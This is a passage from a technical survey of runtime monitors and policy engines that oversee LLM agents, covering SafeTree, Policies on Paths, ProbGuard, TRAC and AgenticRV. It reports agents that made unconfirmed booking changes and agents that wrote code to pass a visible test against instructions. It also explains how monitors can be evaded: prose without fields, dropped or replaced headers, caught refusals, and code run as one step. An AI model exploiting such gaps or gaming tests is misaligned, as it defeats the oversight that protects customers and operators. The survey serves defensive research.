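4. After a withdrawal or deposit, the session returns to step 2.

The client's monitor needs only the client's part of this protocol. If the balance is 100, the monitor lets through a withdrawal of 10 and drops one of 150. Bocchi and colleagues prove that if every participant either has a monitor or has passed the check in advance, the whole network follows the global type. The network needs no central monitor, and the monitors do not change the behaviour of participants that follow the protocol.

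However, dropping a message can leave the session stuck. In their model, when the monitor drops a program's message, the program carries on as if the message had been sent. After a blocked withdrawal of 150, the client would wait for a new balance while the server waited for the client's choice. An agent might recover if the gate reported the refusal to it, but the protocol would have to allow another attempt.

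Each monitor also has only the values that its participant has sent or received. Suppose A sends a number *x* to B, B sends a message to C, and C must then send A a number smaller than *x*. C's monitor has no record of *x*, so it cannot check C's message. Bocchi and colleagues call a global type "monitorable" only if the sender and receiver of every message both have all the values in that message's condition. (The word has a different sense in runtime verification.) To make the example rule monitorable, the manager would have to send the approval to the mail agent as well as the intake agent.

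Participants can join during a session. A program receives an invitation to play a particular role, and its monitor checks that the program may take that role. A router then records who is playing the role and directs messages for the role to that program. The designer has to list the roles but doesn't need to know in advance who will fill them. The Ocean Observatories Initiative, an American ocean-sensor project, built these monitors into its infrastructure. In *Practical interruptible conversations*, Hu, Neykova and colleagues extended the protocol language to let participants interrupt a conversation, and implemented the method for Python programs.

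### Which assumptions hold for agents

The four approaches leave different things open until the run:

| Approach | What people must supply beforehand | What the run can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in a BPEL engine | the workflow, the service interfaces and any backup services | which service answers a call |
| LTL-FO+ | the message fields that the rules refer to | the values in the fields and the order of messages |
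| Planning from history expressions | a certified description of each service's behaviour | which path each service takes within its description |
| Session-type monitors | a global protocol with all its roles | who plays each role |

Message fields carry over to agents best, because tool calls usually have named arguments. But messages between agents are often ordinary prose, which LTL-FO+ handles badly. If a message lacks a field, the monitor treats that field as an empty set of values, and any statement about every member of an empty set is true. Suppose a rule requires an earlier approval for every record number in the "record" field of an outgoing email. A prose summary of *r* has no such field, so the rule holds and the monitor lets the email out without warning. To prevent this, the company's software would have to attach the record number to the message and refuse any message that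 lacks one.

Behavioural descriptions are the hardest part of this approach to apply to agents. Bartoletti and colleagues derive these descriptions from a service's code, but an agent's code is mostly a loop and a set of tools. A description guaranteed to cover everything the agent might do would have to allow its tools in nearly any order. If a policy forbade writing after reading, the planner would then reject every agent that has both read and write tools. This would amount to checking permissions, and would no longer distinguish safe paths from unsafe ones.

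Recent work on contracts for agents uses weaker descriptions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains that software contracts do not transfer directly to agents because natural-language prompts replace types and the agent's behaviour is partly random. The framework it builds on therefore defines compliance in terms of probability. This definition may be enough to compare agents, but it can't replace a monitor, because an agent that usually complies may still leak a record.

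In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract specifies preconditions, limits and a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining a task or passing it to someone else. It does not fix the sequence of tool calls, so it suits an agent that can do the same job in several ways. However, whether an outcome is acceptable can only be judged after it occurs.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) stays closer to runtime verification. Its contracts pair an assumption with a guarantee, both written as temporal formulas about the agent's tool calls, and a monitor evaluates them on the actual trace. This does not require a complete description of the agent. However, some guarantees only require a response to come eventually, and the contract stays active until it does.

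A protocol can also constrain an agent that has no behavioural description. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) shows this with a software library of the same name. The developer declares which tools are allowed in each state of a conversation. On every turn, the library offers the model only the tools allowed in the current state and rejects any other call before it takes effect. In the first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list. Sikaroudi then explained in the prompt that tools become available step by step.

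Sikaroudi tested Concordat on 50 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before the agent changes a booking. Simulated customers first answered the request for confirmation with "just do it and stop asking", and said yes only if the agent asked again. The benchmark's standard agent made changes without a yes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with the older gpt-4.1, while the Concordat agent never did.

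Task success did not differ significantly between the two agents. With Haiku, the Concordat agent passed 105 runs and the standard agent passed 112; with gpt-4.1, they passed 22 and 20, respectively. In most of the Haiku runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent had transferred the customer to a human after repeated refusals.

In the first batch of Haiku runs, τ-bench gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks in which the agent made an unconfirmed change, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. A check on the final state cannot detect that the agent skipped the confirmation, so the confirmation rule is a path rule, like the rule about *r*.

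Concordat's score of zero is less impressive than it looks, as Sikaroudi acknowledges, because the gate and the measurement use the same test for consent. The test checks for "yes", "yep" or "yeah" in the customer's latest message, so it would accept "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a button for real deployments. A click needs no interpretation, and the rest of the conversation can stay in natural language.

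Concordat's protocol covers one agent's conversation, and Sikaroudi leaves projecting a global protocol onto several agents for future work. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) extends ZipperGen, a framework that already derives programs for several agents from one global workflow.

For the example rule, a company could write a global protocol with a manager, an intake agent, a summarising agent and a mail agent. The manager would send the approval for *r* to the mail agent, whose monitor would block every email in that session until the approval arrived. The intake agent could still find a summarising agent in a registry during the run and invite it to play that role. But if the summarising agent then tried to call a translator, its monitor would have to refuse the call, even if the release of *r* had been approved, because the protocol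 has no translator role. The designer could add a general "helper" role, but would have to specify what helpers may send, and to whom, without knowing what they will be used for.

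## SafeTree: rules over the whole tree of service calls

*SafeTree* (Grewal, Godfrey and Hsu, 2025) describes a monitor that follows calls to any depth, with rules that can leave most of the call graph unspecified. By contrast, a session-type protocol has to list every role in advance, and a BPEL engine can check only the calls that its own workflow makes.

SafeTree is designed for microservices, in which an application consists of many small programs that call one another over a network. The team that sets a safety rule, such as a compliance team, often has no access to the services' code, so SafeTree treats each service as a black box and reads only the requests and responses that pass between services.

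### A rule that no single hop can express

Administrators of microservice applications can already restrict which services call each other. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running microservices, can allow or forbid all traffic between two services. A service mesh such as Istio offers finer control. It gives every service a proxy, a small program that intercepts each request and response. An administrator can program the proxy to accept one kind of request from a given caller and refuse another. Both tools support only single-hop rules, which cover one caller and the service it calls directly.

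The running example in *SafeTree* is a hospital application. A service called Frontend passes a request for a medical test to a service called Test. Test calls De-identify, which removes personal details from the patient's record, and then Lab, which sends the record to an outside laboratory. To comply with American privacy law, the hospital wants De-identify to run before Lab. Single-hop rules have to let Test call both services, so they can't prevent it from calling Lab first or skipping De-identify.

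Putra, Bajaber and colleagues (2026), in *eMicro*, measured how quickly single-hop rules become less accurate as paths get longer. They took real request paths from Alibaba and added false ones, made by joining calls that were each valid but had never formed that chain. Single-hop rules classified 99.9% of the two-hop paths correctly, but only 0.3% of the six-hop paths. Many of the false chains might be harmless in practice, so these figures measure how much the rules fail to rule out, not how much damage would follow.

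### Calls and returns as brackets

SafeTree requires synchronous calls, in which the caller waits for a response before it continues. The call graph of one request is then a tree, and each call begins and ends inside its caller's own call, like a pair of brackets. With ⟨T for a call to Test and T⟩ for its response, and with F, D and L for the other services, the correct hospital request is:

⟨F ⟨T ⟨D D⟩ ⟨L L⟩ T⟩ F⟩

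A sequence like this, in which each call is matched with its return, is called a nested word. An ordinary finite automaton cannot match calls with returns at unlimited depth, because a fixed number of states cannot count an unlimited number of open calls. A visibly pushdown automaton (VPA) also has a stack. It pushes one symbol at each call and pops one at each return, so the type of event alone determines whether it pushes or pops.

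A small VPA can check that any service that calls Lab has itself called De-identify first. (SafeTree's own automaton for the hospital is larger.) It has three states: N, for "the current service has not called De-identify", Y, for "it has", and X, for "violated". It starts in N and follows these rules:

1. On a call to Lab in state N, push N and move to X. The automaton then stays in X for good.
2. On any other call, push the current state and move to N, since the newly called service has not called anything yet.
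3. On a return from De-identify, pop the stack and move to Y.
4. On any other return, pop the stack and move to the state that was on top.

The VPA accepts the correct request because it never reaches X:

| Event | State afterwards | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨F | N | N |
| ⟨T | N | N N |
| ⟨D | N | N N N |
| D⟩ | Y | N N |
| ⟨L | N | N N Y |
| L⟩ | Y | N N |
| T⟩ | N | N |
| F⟩ | N | empty |

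Now suppose Frontend requests tests for two patients. The first request to Test stops after De-identify, and the second goes straight to Lab:

⟨F ⟨T ⟨D D⟩ T⟩ ⟨T ⟨L L⟩ T⟩ F⟩

The first four events are the same as before and leave the automaton in Y. When the first Test call returns, the automaton pops N and moves back to N. The second Test call leaves it in N, so the call to Lab moves it to X and the automaton rejects the tree. A monitor that tracked only whether De-identify had ever run would have accepted this request, although De-identify never ran on the second patient's record.

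Temporal logic can also express rules of this kind. CaRet, which Rajeev Alur, Kousha Etessami and P. Madhusudan introduced in 2004, extends LTL with operators for calls and returns. *Logic Column 11* explains that CaRet's "abstract" versions of "next" and "until" consider only the events of the current procedure and skip everything inside the calls it makes. A typical CaRet rule is that if one condition holds before a procedure is called, another must hold after it returns. However, CaRet has no operator that moves only downwards in the tree, and *POTL* (2019) identifies such an operator as a requirement for rules limited to a single subtree. Later logics add operators of this type.

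### Writing policies for trees

SafeTree's policies use regular expressions, which are patterns over service names. In these patterns, !Lab means any service except Lab, an asterisk means any number of repetitions, an underscore means any sequence of services, and a plus sign means "or". Each policy names the service at the root of the subtree it covers. For example, this policy keeps requests from European users away from the main database, however many services lie in between:

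start Frontend-EU : call-sequence Frontend-EU (!Database)*

"Call-sequence" policies concern the order of calls, regardless of which service made them. Other policies concern the shape of the tree. One requires every call that Test makes to lead to a call to Payment, directly or through other calls, so that the hospital bills for each test in a batch.

The published policy for the de-identification rule also concerns the shape of the call tree. It requires Test to call De-identify and later Lab. The policy differs from the rule in two cases. If Test calls Lab, then De-identify, then Lab again, the last two calls satisfy the policy, even though the first sent out an unprotected record. If Test de-identifies a record but never calls Lab, it violates the policy, even though no record left the hospital.

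Grewal and colleagues offer an additional policy on the order of calls, for a team that wants exactly one Lab call per test, after De-identify. A team that only wants to forbid Lab calls before De-identify could write:

start Test : call-sequence (Test (!Lab)*) + (Test (!Lab)* De-identify _)

The first half covers requests that never reach Lab, and the second covers requests in which De-identify comes before any Lab call. Neither version checks which record Test sends, so Test could call De-identify, ignore the result and send the original record to Lab.

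### Passing the state along with the request

No single proxy handles all the events in a tree, so a central monitor would need a report from every service. SafeTree instead sends the automaton's state along with the request in an HTTP header (a labelled field in a web request). Its compiler turns each policy into a VPA and then into one small filter per service. When a request reaches Test, the filter in Test's proxy reads the state from the header, updates it for a call to Test, and writes it back. When Test responds, the filter updates the state again for the return.

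The stack grows with the depth of the calls, but the proxies only have to pass the monitor's state to each other. A return always pops the symbol that its matching call pushed, and the same proxy handles both, so that proxy can keep the symbol in its own memory until the response comes. Grewal and colleagues prove that this distributed monitor reaches the same result as a central one.

The weak point is the service itself. A proxy can't tell which incoming request caused which outgoing one, so the service has to copy the header across. Many applications already do this for distributed tracing, which engineers use to find slow or failing services. An earlier paper by Grewal, Godfrey and Hsu (2023), in *Expressive Policies For Microservice Networks*, spells out the route the header has to take:

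- The first call a service makes carries the header from the request it received.
- Each later call carries the header from the response to the call before it.
- The service's own response carries the header from its last call's response.

Without the second step, Test would copy only the header it had received, and the call to Lab would carry the state from before De-identify ran. The small automaton above would then report a violation in a correct request. A service that drops the header loses the history, and a compromised service could replace the header with an old one.

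eMicro avoids this dependence on the services. It tracks requests inside the operating system's kernel, so most applications need no changes, and it handles asynchronous calls as well. However, eMicro's policies read only the path from the first service down to the current call. In the hospital, the path to Lab is Frontend, Test, Lab. De-identify is on a separate branch, so eMicro could not check that it ran first unless the hospital rearranged its services so that De-identify called Lab.

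### What the checks cost

Grewal and colleagues tested SafeTree on a simple hospital application that they wrote and on a hotel booking application from DeathStarBench, a public benchmark. The average request tree had 6 nodes in the first and 4.5 in the second. For the policies they tested, the automata had between 6 and 38 states, so the header needed at most 6 bits. The number of states can grow exponentially as policies are nested more deeply, but the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

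Each policy added between 0.2 and 1.1 milliseconds to a request. The de-identification policy had the largest automaton and added 0.96 milliseconds in the hospital application, while its hotel counterpart, with an automaton of the same size, added 0.28. To measure the cost of several policies at once, they ran copies of the hotel policy side by side:

| Policies running | Added time per request (ms) |
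|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.610 |
| 4 | 0.676 |

They also generated applications with request trees of 3 to 1,365 nodes. The added time grew linearly with the size of the tree, averaging 0.082 milliseconds per hop. At that rate, the largest tree would take about 110 milliseconds longer. Trees of around 31 nodes, which is large for the Alibaba services they use as a reference, took at most 2 milliseconds longer. Language models often take seconds over a single step, so the delay would add little to an agent's running time.

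These tests ran on one machine, at a low request rate chosen to avoid queues. They measured time and header space, not how many violations the monitor caught. The argument for its accuracy is a proof that each compiled automaton accepts exactly the trees its policy allows.

### When a request could be blocked

The prototype logs violations without blocking them, and only after the whole tree has finished, so the laboratory may already have the record by then. Grewal and colleagues expect that an extended version could block some requests before the tree finishes, depending on the policy.

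Call-sequence policies are the most promising because a proxy can refuse any request that would make the pattern impossible to complete. It could stop a request at Database under the European policy and one at Lab under the order policy for Test.

The published de-identification policy cannot be enforced this way. If Test calls Lab first, the verdict stays undecided until Test responds, because Test may still call De-identify and then Lab again. The proxy could then withhold the response from Frontend, but the laboratory would already have the record. Two policies that seem to express the same requirement can therefore differ in whether a gate can prevent the harm.

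Blocking requests is feasible in such systems. The 2023 design, which used finite automata without a stack, included filters that refuse a request at the last service if the required steps have not taken place. In Putra and colleagues' tests, eMicro dropped all requests from three kinds of attack, let legitimate traffic through, and added less than 10 microseconds per request.

### Services that the policy never named

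SafeTree compiles a policy for a fixed set of service names and generates a filter for each service. Suppose someone later deploys a service called Translate without recompiling. Its proxy has no filter, so calls to it produce no events for the monitor. If Translate copies the header, the state passes through unchanged, and the monitor treats a call from Translate to Lab as a call from whichever service called Translate. The monitor could still detect a missing De-identify call. But another of the hospital's policies forbids the Vault service, which stores patient records, from calling any service. If Vault called Translate and Translate called nothing further, the monitor would miss the violation because it would have no record of Vault's call.

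Recompiling with the new name gives Translate a filter. The policies may not need to change, because "!Lab" and the underscore cover new services automatically. This is convenient for a translator, but "!Lab" would also cover a second outside laboratory, and Test could then send unprotected records there without breaking the policy.

The hospital could instead list the services that Test may call and treat calls to any others as violations. Similarly, eMicro by default drops any request whose path no policy allows. Both approaches are safer, but they would also block a harmless helper that an agent has just found in a registry, just as a session-type protocol excludes a translator that has no role.

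### The example rule in SafeTree

To apply SafeTree to the rule about customer record *r*, suppose every agent and tool is a service with its own proxy, and all calls are synchronous. The intake agent asks for a manager's approval by calling a service named Approve, and every email to an outside address goes through a service named Send. The company could then write:

start Intake : call-sequence (Intake (!Send)*) + (Intake (!Send)* Approve _)

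In the original trace, the calls are Intake, Database, Registry, Summarise, Mail and Send. There is no call to Approve, so the call to Send breaks the policy, and an extended SafeTree could refuse the request there. In the second run, the intake agent calls Approve after reading the database, so the email may go out. The email is identical in both runs, but the header carried through the summarising agent and the mail agent is different. The summarising agent has to pass the header on, and the company has to compile a filter for that agent if the policy is to count calls to it.

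However, SafeTree checks only the names of services, not the arguments of calls. If the manager approves the release of a different record, the policy still allows the email about *r*. It would also allow the email if the manager refused, because the call to Approve happened either way. The company could fix this second problem by having Approve call another service, Released, only when the manager says yes, and naming Released instead of Approve in the policy. Doing the same for individual records would require a separate service for each one, and SafeTree would have to be recompiled for every new record.

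The policy is also too strict in some cases. It blocks an email about a delivery until someone has approved something, even if no agent has read a customer record. And it cannot use an approval from an earlier request, because each request has its own tree.

Agents often delegate several tasks at once, which breaks the assumption that calls are synchronous. Returns may then arrive in a different order from the calls, and part of the tree may still be unfinished when the monitor must give a verdict. Grewal and colleagues leave open how to write policies for such runs, a problem that Causal Past Logic addresses for agent workflows. Grewal's *Safe&lt;T&gt;* lists two follow-up projects. SafePar, for asynchronous calls, is in preparation, and SafeNom, for policies that depend on data, is under submission. A rule that ties an approval to *r* depends on data, and monitors such as MonPoly can already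 check rules of this kind.

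## Policies on Paths: scoring each action against the history before it

SafeTree's policies use only the names of services, and each verdict is yes or no. Kaptein and colleagues propose broader rules that can also use the content of each step and allow for uncertainty. An organisation runs one program, the Policy Engine, for all its agents. Before an agent acts, the engine scores the proposed action against what has happened so far. It then allows the action, pauses it (for example, to ask a person), or blocks it and ends the task.

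The paper sets out a framework and reports no experiment. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that sells this kind of engine.

### The policy function

A policy *j* is a function with four inputs:

π*ⱼ*(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

- *A* is the agent, with its registered purpose, owner and tools.
- *P* is the path so far, a list of completed steps with the type, input and output of each.
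- *s* is the proposed action. It has a type and an input, but no output yet.
- Σ is state shared across agents, such as a record of which agents have read which kinds of data.

The result is the probability that carrying out *s* violates the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can recompute a past decision from the log. A language model can still judge an action, but its judgement becomes a step in the path.

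Access control is the special case that returns 0 if the action's type is on the agent's allowed list and 1 otherwise. It ignores the path, so it gives the email about record *r* the same score whether or not a manager approved it. Prompting is not a case of the function, because an instruction does not score the agent's proposed actions.

Kaptein and colleagues give eight example policies:

| Policy | Score | Inputs |
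|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | 1 if the agent's definition has changed since registration | *A* |
| Documentation | 1 if the purpose, risk class or owner is missing | *A* |
| Time restriction | 1 outside permitted hours | *A* |
| Personal-data check | 1 if the action would access personal data and no check came earlier | *P*, *s* |
| Approval | 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an external action and no human approval came earlier | *A*, *P*, *s* |
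| Data exfiltration | for an external send, the highest data sensitivity so far as a share of the maximum; otherwise 0 | *P*, *s*, Σ |
| Information barrier | 1 if the agent has accessed data on one side of a barrier and the action involves the other side | *A*, *P*, *s*, Σ |
| Execution bounds | rises with the number of steps and reaches 1 at a set limit | *P* |

The engine can evaluate the first three before a task starts. This leaves a gap in the time restriction, because a task that starts a minute before closing time can run past it.

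The engine keeps a small state vector for each task, so it does not need to reread the whole path at every step. The vector holds values such as the highest sensitivity so far, whether a person has approved, and the number of steps. Suppose a task reads data at sensitivity levels 2, 3 and 0 on a scale up to 5. The stored maximum goes from 2 to 3 and stays there, so the exfiltration policy gives any later external email a score of 3/5, or 0.6.

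Like the stored bits for past-time formulas, the vector saves space without losing any information the eight policies need. It stays small only because none of these policies distinguishes one record from another. A policy that ties each approval to a particular record needs a set of records, which grows with the task.

### Combining the scores

The engine combines the policies' scores into the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

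*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

If two policies have violation probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, then *v* = 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. This multiplication assumes that the violations are independent, given the path and the action, but violations of two policies about the same email will often be related. If every violation of the first policy also violates the second, *v* should be 0.3, and if the two violations never occur together, it should be 0.5.

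The assumption also makes the score depend on the number of policies. If an administrator enters the 0.3 policy twice by mistake, the two copies alone give a score of 0.51, although the agent's behaviour is the same. Twenty policies at 0.05 each give 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues list such interactions as an open problem and recommend that organisations first run new policies in a mode that only logs the scores.

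A larger problem is that nobody has calibrated the scores. If 0.6 were a calibrated probability, about 60% of the actions with that score would be violations, but the exfiltration policy's 0.6 is only a ratio of two sensitivity levels. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem because it needs many runs in which people have marked the actual violations, and not enough of these exist yet.

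### A risk budget for the fleet

The engine is meant to complete as much valuable work as possible while keeping total expected violations across the fleet below a budget *B*. Each task contributes its terminal violation score, the value of *v* at its last step, to that total. With *B* = 0.1, the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment.

Adding up expected violations does not require independence. It does require each task's number to be the probability that the task contained a violation, and the score at the last step may be something else. Suppose record *r* has sensitivity 3 out of 5, only the exfiltration policy is in force, and the engine ends a task when the score exceeds 0.7:

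1. An agent proposes an external email based on *r*. The score is 0.6, so the engine lets it through.
2. The agent writes a note in an internal log and finishes. This step sends nothing outside, so the score is 0.
3. The task's terminal score is 0, and the email uses none of the budget.

With a limit of 0.5, the engine would have ended the task at the email. By the paper's definition, a terminated task keeps the score it had when stopped, so this task would have used 0.6 of the budget. Preventing the leak would therefore count against the organisation, although allowing it would not.

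The approval, exfiltration and barrier policies all judge whether the next action is a violation, and they return 0 for a harmless one, whatever came before. The score can therefore miss an earlier violation, although Kaptein and colleagues argue that each score already reflects the path because the policies take the path as an input. A simple repair would be to store the highest score among the actions that ran and count that instead.

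Delegation complicates the budget further. A sub-agent produces its own path and its own scores, and the paper leaves open how its violations should count. At a minimum, Kaptein and colleagues want the highest sensitivity and any barrier tags to pass back to the delegating agent. If the sub-agent's score also went into its parent's score, and the budget included both tasks, one leak could count twice. (How much authority the sub-agent receives in the first place is a matter for delegation credentials.)

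Policies on paths can also miss actions inside generated code. An agent may write a script that reads *r* and posts it to an outside address, then run the script as a single step. The path would then contain one code execution, with no separate read or send to check against a policy. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such code in a sandbox that reports each system call as a step, but they leave the integration unsolved.

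"Policies on Paths" also assumes that agents do not plan around the scores, an assumption it describes as reasonable as of March 2026. Vaid's experiments give some reason to doubt it, since agents in them wrote code to pass a visible test after the instructions had forbidden doing so.

### The engine in practice

Kyvvu's engine is a working version of the framework, but its documentation describes rules that only pass or fail. Each failure has a severity, and by default the engine allows the action, warns or blocks according to the most severe failure. This avoids counting related violations twice, but the result is not a probability. The target is to check ten policies against a history of 20 steps in under half a millisecond.

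According to the paper, only enforced compliance, where no action can bypass the engine, gives guarantees. In Kyvvu's library, the agent's program calls the engine before each step. If the engine refuses a step, the program receives an error, which it can catch and then carry on. The engine's ability to block actions therefore depends on the code around it. AgenticRV, a later system, sets out conditions under which blocking works. If Kyvvu's engine cannot load any policies, it allows every action by default, although customers can change this setting. Kaptein and colleagues regard blocking as the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees.

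Policies are also easy to get wrong. One example in the documentation is meant to stop an agent from sending a message without human approval if it has read customer and product data and called a model. The rule uses "all of" to combine these conditions with the absence of approval. In this library, a rule passes when it evaluates to true, so the example as printed allows the unapproved message and blocks every other step. Putting "not" in front of the whole rule fixes this mistake, which the documentation warns against just before the example.

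### Learning probabilities from past runs

One possible source of real probabilities is to count what agents have done before. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, describes a system that does this during the run. It builds a Markov decision process, which is a model with a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action:

1. A developer lists the states and actions in a configuration file and adds a logging call to the agent's code.
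2. Each logged step updates the counts from which AgentGuard estimates the probabilities.
3. A background process regularly passes the model to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. Storm calculates quantities such as the highest probability of reaching a given state.
4. If a result crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

Koohestani illustrates the design with RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. The model can estimate the chance of a successful fix and the expected number of cycles, so an operator could stop a repair that keeps repeating steps without progress. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, with no measured effect on safety. Because the analysis runs in the background, a result may arrive after the action it concerns.

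The "highest probability" is a maximum over the agent's possible choices, because a Markov decision process does not specify how often the agent makes each one. Suppose that after reading *r*, an agent emails a summary outside the company in 25% of runs and files it internally in the rest, and that 40% of the emails lack approval. The observed rate of violations is 10%, but the model checker returns 40%, the rate if the agent always sent the email. This worst case is useful for a safety rule, but the highest probability of *success* can be far above the agent's real success rate.

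Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, tested a related design. They used a Markov chain, which includes the agent's observed choices in its probabilities, and learned it before deployment. The monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In simulated household tasks, the results were:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
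| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the task below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the task below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, but also most of the work. Warning the agent let far more of the work get done. In a driving simulator, the monitor flagged no safe runs at a threshold of 0.3, but 75% of them at 0.5. Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs. They calculated that a formal guarantee for the household models would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

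In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran 40 office and technical tasks several times each and fitted a Markov chain over five risk levels for each of four task categories. On 72 test runs, their monitor caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs.

However, the task category alone predicts violations nearly as well. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 technical runs. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without checking any steps, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%), with false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The chain may still help to time a warning, but these figures are weak evidence that it can distinguish dangerous paths from safe ones within a category.

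A learned model is of little use when a call graph has not occurred before. ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to every permitted transition so that the model doesn't treat unseen events as impossible. If a state has three permitted successors and no recorded visits, each successor gets a probability of 1/3. If one of them is a violation, the monitor would report a risk of 33%, based entirely on the number of successors.

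A coarser model could group a newly found summarising agent with other summarising agents and reuse their counts. This works if the new agent behaves like the others, which the company doesn't yet know. Rare violations can be missed even on familiar paths. If a violation happens once in a thousand runs, there is about a 97% chance that it won't appear in 30 runs.

### TRAC: rewriting the rule and sampling the next steps

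*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC, which gets its probabilities from the agent's own model instead of from past runs. In TRAC, a labeller, often a language model, marks which propositions are true at each step, and an exact procedure called formula progression checks their order.

Progression rewrites the rule after each event into whatever the rest of the run must satisfy. For "until", the rewriting follows this pattern:

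*p* U *q* becomes: *q* holds now, or *p* holds now and *p* U *q* must hold from the next event on

In this notation, the example rule about record *r* is (¬send U approve) ∨ G ¬send, which means that no email goes out before an approval, and if no approval comes, no email goes out at all. When the intake agent reads *r*, neither "send" nor "approve" is true, so the formula stays the same. If the manager then approves, the formula becomes "true" and the rule is satisfied, but if an email goes out first, the formula becomes "false" and the rule is violated.

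The version of TRAC that intervenes resets the formula after every definite verdict so that it can catch repeated violations. Here, that would cause a false refusal. The approval satisfies the rule, so the monitor restores the original formula and then treats the email the manager has just approved as a violation. The company could avoid this by adding to the rule that a withdrawal of approval bans emails until a new approval. Because a withdrawal always remains possible, the longer formula never becomes "true", so an approval no longer triggers a reset.

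Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's definite verdicts are correct if every label is correct. The six language models they tested as labellers were right 98–99% of the time in a science game, but only 77–79% of the time in a truck-delivery problem. If errors were independent, a labeller with 98% accuracy would get all the labels right in only 36% of runs that need 50 labels, and one false "approve" could let a leak through.

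Dividing the work still helped. TRAC with a small model as labeller found violations in agents' logs more accurately than much larger models that judged the logs directly. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably improve them, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events. The judges included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old, so current models may do better.

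To predict violations, TRAC samples several continuations of the run from the agent's model, labels them and progresses the formula through each one. The share that breaks the rule is the estimated risk. If the risk over the next three steps is too high, TRAC can do one of the following:

- draw five alternative outputs and use the one with the fewest predicted violations;
- add the remaining part of the rule to the prompt;
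- take the next output from a model told only to follow the rules.

Alamdari and colleagues tried these interventions in three text environments, with 40 runs per method. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. They deliberately chose models that still broke rules fairly often, so the benefit may be smaller for stronger models.

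Unlike counting, sampling doesn't require the call graph to have occurred before. But TRAC's sampled futures contain no new inputs after the current step. If an agent is about to query a registry, the samples cannot include the second agent that the registry will return, or anything that second agent does. A company also can't sample from an outside firm's agent without access to that agent's model.

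Other tests of prediction are not encouraging. *PreAct-Bench*, a benchmark in which models must judge from part of a run whether it will end in an unethical action, remains hard even for strong models. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast the consequences of actions. In office-style workflows, blocking risky actions based on these forecasts raised the safety score of Qwen3.5-27B from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100, but showing the model the forecasts as advice lowered the score to 73.4. Blocking also multiplied token use by 6.3 on average across the models. Some safety gains remained even when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider.

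Conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching reliable error rates to forecasts, could make such scores easier to interpret. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), researchers had not applied it to monitoring agents as of August 2026. The method's guarantees would still depend on new runs resembling the ones used for calibration.

### The example rule with and without prediction

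The policy function can express the example rule without any uncertain score. It returns 1 if the action would send anything derived from *r* outside the company and the shared state contains no approval of *r* for this task. Otherwise it returns 0. The email therefore scores 1 in the original trace and 0 in the run where the manager approved.

The shared state is necessary because the database read and the approval belong to the intake agent's path, while the email belongs to the mail agent's. The paper's own approval policy uses only the acting agent's path, so it would block the approved email if the mail agent is classed as high-risk. It would also accept an approval of some other record. Kyvvu's engine has similar limits, because each agent has its own engine and each task has its own history. Steps in a subtask can carry the parent task's identifier, but the company would have to write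 a rule to match approvals to records across agents.

The summarising agent that the intake agent finds in the registry must also report to the engine. If it doesn't, the company can treat everything it returns as derived from *r*, though this causes more false refusals. Kyvvu's shared state may also take a moment to update across agents, so an email sent just after a manager withdraws approval could still get through.

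Prediction adds little safety because the gate at the email can stop every leak the policy detects. Suppose a model estimates at step 3 that 30% of delegated summaries end in an unapproved email. Refusing the delegation would also block the 70% that don't. It would be better to ask the manager for approval then, so that the mail agent doesn't have to wait for it later.

Forecasts matter more when no gate can block the violation itself. For example, a stricter rule might forbid outsiders from holding a copy of *r* after a manager withdraws approval. The company can prevent a violation only before the email goes out, so it must either refuse all such emails or estimate how likely the manager is to withdraw approval later.

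## AgenticRV: one event interface for LangGraph, MCP and A2A

AgenticRV is a Python library that connects monitors to running agents. It puts all events into one format, so different kinds of monitors can check the same run. It works with MCP, A2A and LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of steps. As part of AgenticRV, Ferrando gives conditions under which a refusal prevents the action, whereas a program that uses Kyvvu's engine can catch a refusal and carry on.

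### From an event to a decision

Ferrando's example is an agent that responds to computer incidents. It collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint of the system, applies a fix and sends a report outside the company. One rule requires an approval and a recent checkpoint before the fix. Another restricts where reports may go and what they may contain. When the agent asks to apply the fix, AgenticRV does the following:

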